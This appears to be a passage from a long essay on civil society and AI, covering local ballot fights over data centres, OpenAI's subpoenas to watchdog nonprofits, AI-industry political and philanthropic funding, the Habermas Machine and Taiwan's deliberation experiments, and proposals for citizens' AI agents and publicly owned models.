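A campaign can win and still leave much unsettled, as happened in Trenton, Ohio. A residents' group, Woodsdale and Trenton Environmental Resistance, petitioned to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The council rejected the petition in August because it had only about 300 valid signatures, fewer than the city required (Nissley, *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?*, 2026).

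The proposal still reached the November ballot. In October, Amazon held an open house about a possible 600-acre data centre. The council withdrew a plan to give residents financial benefits if the ban failed, according to Nissley's *An Amazon 'science fair' and quashed legislation* (2026). The ban passed 80% to 20% and stopped the city from annexing the 600 acres.

Another company, Prologis, was already building a data centre in Trenton. It sued the city within two weeks of the vote, arguing that its earlier approvals still applied, and construction continued, according to Knobel's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (2026). The residents then asked to join the case because they did not trust the city to defend the ban. Their lawyers say the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal", according to Nissley's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved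 data center ban after developer’s challenge* (2026).

In April, about two-thirds of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gave residents a say over large tax subsidies for developers. The vote came too late to affect $458 million that officials had already approved for a $15 billion data centre, WUWM reported. Business groups had sued to block the measure. State governments can also overrule towns on some matters, and Totoni and colleagues report that many local officials fear their state would not let them pass a moratorium.

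### The case for building

Data centres can bring construction jobs, new infrastructure and property tax revenue. Janesville's factory site has been empty for almost two decades and needs about $30 million of environmental cleanup. A Milwaukee business association warned that developers would invest elsewhere rather than risk a referendum. That concern is reasonable in Janesville, because the new rule also applies to housing estates and factories that cost as much as the data centres it covers.

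The tax benefits of a data centre depend on the tax breaks a state offers. An Ohio tax exemption for data centres cost 11 times what the state had first projected in 2025, according to Totoni and colleagues. Mayo argues in *AI Data Centers* (2026), a guide for North Dakotans, that many of the other drawbacks depend on how a company builds and runs its data centre. A town could therefore set conditions on noise, water and electricity instead of banning every project. In Perry, Ohio, more than 87% of voters supported a similar approach, requiring financial guarantees from developers who want certain tax incentives.

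Developers could pay residents to accept the remaining harm, but such offers have not always worked. DeForest, near Madison, turned down a $12 billion data center despite unusually generous promises, according to Kertscher's *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (2026). President Trump's "data center dividend" also seems to have backfired, as Heatmap News reported in *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). Residents may doubt that a company will keep its promises, or object to something that money can't fix.

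A stronger criticism is that a local veto can move the harm to somebody else. If a data centre moves from one Ohio town to the next county, the first town avoids the noise. But towns in much of the United States share a regional electricity grid, so the extra demand can still raise the first town's bills. The second community may also have fewer lawyers and less spare time to oppose it. In 2025 residents of Boxtown, a historically Black part of Memphis, fought the gas turbines that powered a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. The company later installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

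Mahoney points out in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years before the 2026 votes. Statewide standards would help places like Boxtown, because a developer could not escape them by moving to the next county. Taking away the towns' veto would not help these places. New York went further in July 2026 and paused large new data centres for a year, though a developer can still go to another state.

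### Does stopping a building change AI?

Opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch report cited by PBS. That is a large sum even beside the roughly $650 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned early in the year to invest in 2026, much of it in AI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a large project takes several years to build and a delayed one may still open.

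Training the same model in a different county doesn't change how a company tests it or what the company lets customers do with it. If enough towns refused data centers, computing would become scarcer and AI development would probably slow. But companies would still decide which uses to cut, and they might drop a free translation service before a profitable surveillance contract.

Campaigners may have more influence through the politicians who notice them. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio in November, made data centres a central part of his campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers". Senator Ed Markey responded to the ballot results by promising technology executives many subpoenas, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Congress, unlike a planning board, can require companies to explain how they build and test AI. But politicians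 who win votes by opposing data centres may lose interest once construction stops.

Local groups can affect the use of AI more directly by influencing what their governments buy. Reia, Geuns and Bassoff's *Digital Democracy from Below* includes procurement among the less obvious ways to influence technology, along with AI tests written by users instead of engineers. A council that refuses to buy unreliable policing software changes how its police use AI, wherever the software runs.

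### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

National watchdog groups depend on research, publicity and lobbying because they have no site to block or local voters to mobilize. This work usually requires paid staff, so a company can weaken the groups by making their work more expensive.

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI for documents. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit campaigning for SB 53, a California bill that required large AI developers to publish safety plans. NBC News reported that OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's defence against a lawsuit by Musk, one of its founders, who was trying to stop it from restructuring its business.

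Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had involved itself in the dispute by filing a brief on Musk's side. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk, who owns a competitor. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation.

Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. The subpoena had also asked for his communications about SB 53. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, another watchdog that received a subpoena. He said OpenAI had asked for a record of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He later said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, publicly criticised the subpoenas.

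OpenAI could reasonably ask whether a rival had paid for a brief against it. But that doesn't explain why it needed such a wide range of the Midas Project's contacts, or Encode's messages about a state safety bill, since Musk's lawsuit concerned OpenAI's structure. Asking only about money from Musk would have addressed most of the stated concern.

The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which California adopted that September, but they could still discourage smaller groups from joining the next campaign. If a lawyer charges $500 an hour and needs 60 hours to answer a subpoena, the $30,000 fee would be negligible for OpenAI but a tenth of the budget of a group that spends $300,000 a year.

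### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also gave large sums to super PACs, American political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but are not allowed to coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It favours light national regulation of AI over separate state laws. Meta reportedly put $65 million into its own political groups, mainly for state elections.

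Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more AI regulation. The industry therefore funded both sides, though by these early figures it gave much more to the side that wanted less regulation. Supporters of tighter rules also had to rely on a company those rules would affect. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules it can meet more easily than its competitors.

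Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Its spending can also influence legislators in other states, who now have to consider whether sponsoring a similar bill might attract a multimillion-dollar campaign against them.

A super PAC can't work in quite the same way in a vote on a data centre, because it has no candidate to attack over something unrelated to AI. Residents near the site also know a good deal about the subject before they see an advertisement. That may be one reason the industry did so badly in local votes.

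### Who pays civic groups?

AI companies fund civic groups as well as politicians. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 community organisations, an average of about $195,000 each. The money was unrestricted, so recipients could spend it on rent or wages as well as AI. Earlier that year, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide $23 million for an academy where the American Federation of Teachers would train teachers to use AI. The union wants teachers to help decide how schools use the technology, but it will have to criticise these companies if their products harm its members.

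In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, launched Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve people. None of the ten is an AI company's foundation, but funders are often only partly independent of the industry. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety groups, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

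Corporate grants can affect what civic groups tell the government. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues compared large American companies' charitable grants with the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules. Soon after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rule as the company, and its comment resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's explanation of the final rule also resembled the company's comments more closely.

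The companies may have found groups that already agreed with them and paid those groups to speak. An official who believed the comments were independent would still be misled. This is a subtler problem than the forged emails to the air districts, because the groups are real and may believe what they say.

Groups that are short of money will find such grants harder to refuse. In Europe, almost 700 civil society organisations working on human rights answered the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's online *Civic space consultation*, and 42% of them had lost funding in 2025. Groups in trouble may have been more likely to answer, so the figure does not describe all European associations. Respondents often blamed political changes and American funding cuts, so there is little reason to think AI caused most of the losses.

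FRA also found that 70% of respondents in the EU took part in government decision-making at least occasionally, but only 45% thought anyone listened to organisations like theirs. A group with little money or influence may find a technology company's offer of a grant and a seat on an advisory panel attractive.

### Staying independent

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club took about $26 million from people connected with the gas industry, mostly the head of Chesapeake Energy, for its campaign against coal, which competes with gas. The club had probably opposed coal sincerely, but its members and the public could not judge the connection until *Time* revealed it in 2012. Publishing large corporate gifts would have let them judge it earlier. Publishing the name of every small donor could expose people to the retaliation that the NAACP's members faced, so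 a disclosure rule should focus on companies and large funders.

Disclosure does not protect a group from losing a grant. A pooled fund reduces this risk by combining money from several donors and having separate staff choose the recipients. A company that dislikes a report then can't easily punish the group that wrote it, though the company can still leave the pool. The protection is weak if one company provides most of the money.

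An endowment lets a group live on investment income. Donors who dislike the group's work can't take the money back, but few small groups can raise enough. At a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, a watchdog that spends $1 million annually needs $25 million. The endowment should not be invested in AI companies, because the group would lose money whenever its criticism lowered the value of their shares.

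Membership dues come from people who can leave if the group stops representing them. The watchdog would need 25,000 members paying $40 a year to raise the same $1 million. Recruiting that many is difficult for the reason Olson gave, though easier for a union or a residents' group, whose members have more at stake. The Sierra Club had hundreds of thousands of members when it took the gas money, so dues don't guarantee independence.

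Public funding can support groups that serve poor people. In *Let's Protect Democracy*, Civil Society Europe asks the EU to support civil society through the AgoraEU programme in its 2028–2034 budget. A seven-year budget gives groups some security, but a group that criticises governments needs other funders in case the next parliament is less supportive.

None of these sources of money would protect a small group from a large enough lawsuit. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay the pipeline company Energy Transfer more than $660 million over protests at Standing Rock, and a judge later roughly halved the amount. Greenpeace called the case an attempt to silence it, while Energy Transfer said the case was about unlawful conduct and false statements. North Dakota had no law against abusive lawsuits over public participation. California's, in force since 1992, lets a defendant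 ask a court to dismiss a weak case early and make the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. An EU directive, which member states had to put into national law by May 2026, provides similar protection in civil cases with a cross-border element.

These laws mainly protect people who are being sued, so they would have done little for Encode, which received a subpoena in somebody else's lawsuit. American federal courts can narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden and can penalise the lawyers responsible. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California applied the reasoning of the NAACP case to a private lawsuit, ruling that opponents had to show a strong need for a campaign's internal messages before they could demand them. A small group may still need a lawyer to use these rights, so a shared legal defence fund might help it more than another law would.

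## AI tools for public deliberation and for citizens' own use

People discuss difficult questions best in small groups, which is one reason a citizens' assembly costs so much more than a poll. The OECD's 2026 study *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* cites research that puts the ideal group size at 6 to 12 people, and each group usually needs a facilitator. An assembly of 200 people might therefore need about 20 facilitators, and one of 20,000 about 2,000.

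The political scientist James Fishkin describes the problem as a trilemma. Three democratic goals are hard to achieve at once: that many people take part, that they have an equal say, and that they think carefully about the question. An election achieves the first two, while a citizens' assembly achieves the last two but only for the few people in the room. Software that could do some of the facilitators' work might let many more people deliberate.

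### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind built the best-known system of this kind and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The system's participants never speak to one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) compare it to a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes something everyone might accept.

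About five people each spend five minutes writing their opinion on a question. A language model then drafts many possible group statements; *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 as an example. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and the software counts the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election.

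Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are discussing whether to close their high street to cars, and the software predicts these rankings of three drafts:

| Participant | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Close it every day | Close it at weekends | Leave it open |
| Ben | Leave it open | Close it at weekends | Close it every day |
| Chloe | Close it at weekends | Close it every day | Leave it open |

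Counting only first choices would produce a three-way tie. The software instead compares the drafts in pairs. Ben and Chloe prefer weekend closure to daily closure, and Ana and Chloe prefer it to leaving the street open, so weekend closure wins both contests by two to one. Under the Schulze method, the voting rule that Tessler and colleagues mention, a draft that beats every other draft always wins, and a further rule applies when none does. Ten nearly identical drafts in favour of daily closure would not split the vote among its supporters.

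The result depends on the predictions. If the software wrongly predicted that Chloe preferred daily closure to weekend closure, daily closure would win both its contests, and she might never see the draft she liked best.

The participants rank the few drafts that the software returns, and the winner becomes the group's first statement. Each person then writes a critique of it. One person might point out, for example, that his mother can't walk from the car park. The models use the critiques to draft revised statements, the group ranks those, and everyone chooses between the first winner and the winning revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

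### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran several experiments with 5,734 adults in Britain. In one, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator. The mediators received instructions and a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so this doesn't show that the AI is better than a professional. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

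The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. They subtracted the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger, so a group split four to one scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one person switching for every five groups. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read one another's opinions. This is a fair comparison with reading, but the study did not compare the machine with an ordinary conversation.

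Participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They might have done so because they had put more work into it, so the researchers had other groups compare revisions that used their critiques with revisions that ignored them. These groups still preferred the revisions that used their critiques.

Finally, the researchers held an online assembly of 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, chose the participants to match the British population. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

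The assembly heard no experts, although real assemblies usually hear some. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants and depends on them already being informed. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if all five members of a group believe something false, their statement may repeat it.

The researchers have published their questions and data, but no independent replication on the same scale seems to have appeared, and no government seems to have based a decision on the system. The tests also covered groups of at most five people. Tessler and colleagues think newer models could handle hundreds of opinions at once. It is plausible that a model could write a statement from that many opinions, but nobody has shown that 500 people would accept the statement as theirs.

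Some people may not want to take part. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans and found them less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that respondents in such surveys were not judging anything an AI had written. DeepMind's participants judged text they knew an AI had written, but they had already agreed to take part in a study.

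### Taiwan's consultations

Taiwan has used similar software to help write laws, whereas DeepMind's participants had no decision to make. In 2014, protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China. At a minister's request, volunteers from g0v, a group of programmers who build public-interest software, then started vTaiwan, an online consultation process.

Anyone could join the consultations run by vTaiwan in Taiwan. The best known, in 2015, was about Uber and used a program called Polis. People posted short statements and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but could not reply to them, which left little room for quarrels. The software grouped people who voted alike and highlighted statements that had support in every group. Supporters and opponents of Uber agreed on several points, such as insurance for passengers. In 2016 the government created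 a new class of taxi that passengers could book through an app and that did not have to be yellow.

By 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, and its organisers said that about 80% had led to government action. But ministries did not have to follow the results, and a legislator who had helped set up vTaiwan complained that it had no real power. The government used it much less after that. Participants were also volunteers, so their agreement did not show what most Taiwanese people thought.

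The citizens' assembly of March 2024 dealt with that weakness. Taiwanese people were losing large sums to online advertisements that used celebrities' faces to sell fake investments. The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and, from those who volunteered, selected about 450 people who together resembled the population. They met online for a day in groups of about ten, on a platform from Stanford University. They argued with one another directly and put questions to experts. When 514 Chileans used the same platform in 2021, according to the OECD, an automated facilitator shared out speaking time and encouraged everyone to contribute.

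Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, said that more than 85% of participants supported the resulting proposals, which included checking who was buying advertisements and holding platforms liable if they failed to do so. In July 2024 parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to verify and disclose who placed and paid for an advertisement. A platform that ignores its duties may share the fraudster's liability to compensate victims. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million, about $33,000, for advertisements that lacked the required information.

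The assembly deserves only part of the credit for the law, because Taiwan had imposed similar duties for investment advertisements in 2023 and the government already wanted tougher rules on fraud. The participants probably gave the government evidence of public support more than a new idea. That evidence was still useful, because an official dealing with a large technology company could cite the views of 450 people chosen by the ministry instead of 20,000 emails from unknown senders.

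### How common these tools are

The OECD collected 50 cases from 22 countries of AI being used in public participation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a policy brief from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, counts them by task. Fifteen tools sorted or summarised what people wrote, nine answered questions and eight translated. Only four helped run discussions, as the Habermas Machine and the Stanford platform do. The other 14 did work such as transcribing speech, moderating forums or showing how a redesigned street might look.

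Most adoption of AI in citizen participation is ad hoc or in pilots, with local governments in the lead, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*. The OECD found its cases through desk research and warns against generalising from them. Such a search is more likely to find projects that were publicised. Plenty of software is available, since a study for the European Parliament analysed 94 digital participation tools, as DLR Projektträger's *Study* (2026) reports.

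There is much less evidence about whether the tools work. The OECD sorted its cases by task but did not rate their performance, and few of its descriptions include test results. Some results are the organisers' own estimates. Cambridge's council, for example, estimated that software had halved the time it needed to analyse residents' comments on a design guide.

The British government has tested a tool called Consult, which finds themes in responses to public consultations. The OECD reports that a consultation with 30,000 responses normally occupies 25 analysts for three months, or a little over 20 minutes per response. In a 2025 test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult identified themes well and sped up the review, but it had trouble detecting missing themes. The government estimates that using it everywhere would save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year. That is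 about £267 an hour, far more than an analyst earns, so the estimate must include other savings, such as consultants' fees, or be too high.

### What a summary can leave out

Consult's difficulty with missing themes matters because the people most likely to notice an omission are those whose point was left out. DeepMind tested for such omissions by placing each opinion and each statement on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which rose to 36% after the critiques.

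That is reassuring about which side a statement takes, but it is weak evidence that the statement includes particular arguments. A plumber might know that a heat pump won't fit in a common type of cupboard, and a statement could leave out his point even if it gave opponents of heat pumps their full weight. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, observes that researchers know much better how to judge a translation than a synthesis of a political debate.

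An agency can check a summary by having people read a random sample of the original responses. If 1% of 30,000 respondents made the same point, a sample of 300 would contain it about 95% of the time. If only three people made it, the sample would miss it about 97% of the time. So the agency would also need to search for unusual comments, or publish the responses and let people report omissions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that people should be able to trace and contest how a system has represented them, even if most endorse the result.

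Another solution is to publish several statements instead of one. Sara Fish and colleagues have developed a way to choose a set that represents opinions in proportion to how many participants hold them. Roughly, if a report contains five statements, any fifth of the participants who share a view should find it in one of them. A group of that size that firmly disagrees with the majority can then have its own statement instead of a clause in a compromise.

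### When officials ignore the result

In the OECD's 2023 trust survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, a smaller share than in 2021. Governments can ignore a better AI summary of public input just as easily. The OECD says that AI cannot repair the weak connection between participation and decisions, and vTaiwan's history supports this.

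Rules that require politicians to respond can help more. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council has been choosing topics for randomly selected assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament can reject the assemblies' recommendations, but it must debate them and explain any rejection in public.

### Who controls the software

An organisation that runs a deliberation can influence the result through its choice of question, experts and facilitators. When the deliberation uses software, the software's designers have some of that influence too. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy built into the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises the argument: the choice of training data, voting rule and goal all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The same paper also cites Volpe, who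 objects that the machine aims at consensus, whereas Habermas did not think deliberation should be steered towards it.

Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement that records their disagreement. They also checked whether their online assembly had moved towards positions the machine's statements favoured, and found no significant link. That test makes a large bias less likely but could have missed a small one. A skeptic could reasonably want an independent group to repeat the test, especially since Google researchers ran the study and opinion on asylum moved by 12 points.

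Polis is open source, so anyone can inspect the software and recalculate how it grouped the votes. A language model is harder to inspect even when its code and weights are public. Lazar and Cuéllar argue that people who lose a vote will accept the result only if they can see how it came about, so binding decisions need simple procedures. A council could reasonably let a language model draft the options as long as people then voted on them with an ordinary ballot.

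### Practice in persuading other people

Tocqueville valued associations partly because members learn to give way to one another. In a Habermas Machine session, each participant writes only to the software. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this method leaves out nonverbal cues and the chance to build relationships.

*Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI has made mediators faster without reducing the work for participants, who still have to read, write and come back. To address this, it presents a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. This would solve the problem of time, but a person whose agent did all the arguing would get no practice in it and might never hear a good reason to change her mind.

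Experience suggests that discussion can have lasting effects. Fishkin and colleagues brought together about 500 American voters for a weekend in 2019 and found that a year later they were more politically engaged than a comparison group. No similar study seems to have followed people who used an AI mediator. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 deliberative assemblies worldwide and treats the skills participants gain as part of the assemblies' purpose.

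Organisers can protect those skills by using AI for other tasks. In Deschutes County, Oregon, 30 residents spent two weekends in 2024 discussing youth homelessness and agreed on 23 recommendations. The residents did the arguing themselves, and AI transcribed the sessions and helped the facilitators make sense of them.

### Cheaper ballot initiatives

AI could also help people write laws without much deliberation. In some countries and American states, citizens can force a public vote on a proposed law by collecting enough signatures. The political scientist David Altman has long seen such votes as a safety valve when governments stop responding to citizens. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026), he argues that AI will make these votes cheaper and more frequent by drafting the text, finding likely supporters and tailoring the campaign to each voter.

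Altman fears that AI will weaken civil society, because a wealthy backer might organise in days an initiative that once took activists years. He imagines a European country in 2029 where AI personas create a false impression of consensus and voters approve mass deportations by 58%. He prefers a future in which AI supports deliberation before a vote, with watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms.

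The drafting part of this forecast is already realistic, but the rest is less certain. Altman writes that AI-driven interference lay behind several recent electoral shocks, and he sees similar dynamics in the 2016 Brexit vote, though that took place years before chatbots could write propaganda. It is very hard to show that fake content decided any of these votes. Signatures are harder to fake than comments because officials check them, as Janesville's clerk did. Rich campaigns could already pay people to collect signatures, so AI may help poorer groups more at that stage.

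Oregon has tried adding deliberation to these votes. Starting in 2010, panels of about 20 randomly chosen voters each spent several days studying a ballot measure and wrote a page of findings for the official voters' pamphlet. Researchers found that people who read the page knew more about the measure. A panel costs far less than a campaign and would be useful whether people or software had written the proposal.

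### AI agents that work for citizens

Lazar and Cuéllar propose giving citizens their own AI agents, with three roles. As a "cognitive prosthetic", an agent would help someone act on her considered goals, for example by choosing which news to show her or explaining a planning notice before the deadline. As a shield, it would hide her online traces, warn her about a manipulative AI companion and block cyberattacks. As an advocate, it would assert her rights. With an expert agent, a small nonprofit might have needed less of a lawyer's time to answer OpenAI's subpoena.

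Early versions of all three exist, though most do much less than Lazar and Cuéllar have in mind:

- MAPLE, a nonprofit platform, uses AI to summarise bills in Massachusetts, where legislators file more than 6,000 a year.
- Consumer Reports, an American membership organisation, has an app called Permission Slip that asks companies to delete users' data or stop selling it.
- People's Law School, a Canadian nonprofit, has a chatbot that explains legal rights to people in British Columbia.

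The OECD says the use of AI agents in public participation remains very limited. People who rely on an automated advocate may be trusting an untested service. The American company DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission said the company had never tested whether the service was as good as a human lawyer.

The cost depends on how much the agent does. A country with 10 million adults that bought each of them a $20 monthly subscription would spend $2.4 billion a year. If it paid only for ten civic tasks per person, at 20 cents each, it would spend $20 million. Lazar and Cuéllar expect capable agents to become so cheap that citizens won't need the best ones. That argument works for tasks like reading a planning notice, but in a dispute a tenant's agent has to compete with the landlord's, and the landlord may be able to afford a better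 one.

Whoever runs the agent would also learn a lot about its user and could influence what she notices. The Canadian chatbot runs on a model from OpenAI, so even a nonprofit's chatbot may depend on a company. A union or consumer group could run agents for its members and would have a stronger reason to be loyal to them than a company would. Lazar and Cuéllar suggest that associations could also use agents to consult millions of members and to represent communities where they have too few staff. Skocpol's history suggests a risk that leaders who can consult members through software will stop holding branch meetings.

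### Publicly owned models

A government or university can reduce this dependence by building its own model. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data, methods and weights are public. A nonprofit service called Public AI lets people use Apertus without running their own servers. The Dutch government has given €13.5 million to GPT-NL, a model that public research organisations are building.

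Those sums are tiny compared with what the largest AI companies spend, and the public models are much less capable than the best commercial ones. They can translate a leaflet or summarise a council meeting, but they are a poor choice for a difficult legal dispute. A government that only wants an independent service could avoid most of the cost by hosting a model that someone else has released for free.

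Public ownership of an AI model moves control from a company to a state, which can both help and harm groups that criticise the state. A government could change how its model answers questions about protests, or read what a union asks it. Releasing the model openly limits these risks, because groups can keep a copy and run it on their own computers. Independent management would also help, as it does for public broadcasters, but politicians could still take back the funding, as Congress did with American public broadcasting.

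### Subsidised computing for civic groups

Most public computing programmes serve researchers. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. An official task force had estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. SB 53, the California law that Encode campaigned for, also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but building it will require separate funding.

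Residents' groups and small charities need far less computing than a laboratory. A $20 monthly subscription for each of 50,000 groups would cost $12 million a year. Advising them all would cost about four times as much, $50 million a year, if each adviser were paid $50,000 a year and could help 50 groups.

The advice may be the better investment, since some groups have already done useful work with modest tools. The OECD describes how Silent Cry, a Michigan organisation that supports prisoners' mental health, used an open-source program to analyse interviews with people who had left prison and identify what made their return difficult. Journalists' organisations in Brazil and Mexico built a detector for online attacks on reporters. Both projects needed people who knew what to look for and how to use the results.

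AI companies already offer nonprofits discounts, but although these cost taxpayers nothing, the companies set the terms. A publicly funded voucher that groups could spend with any supplier, or on their own equipment, would leave them freer to criticise an AI company. Officials should not choose the recipients case by case, because they could reward friendly groups. Giving every registered association the same amount would be safer, although a government like Correa's in Ecuador could still exclude its critics by refusing to register them.
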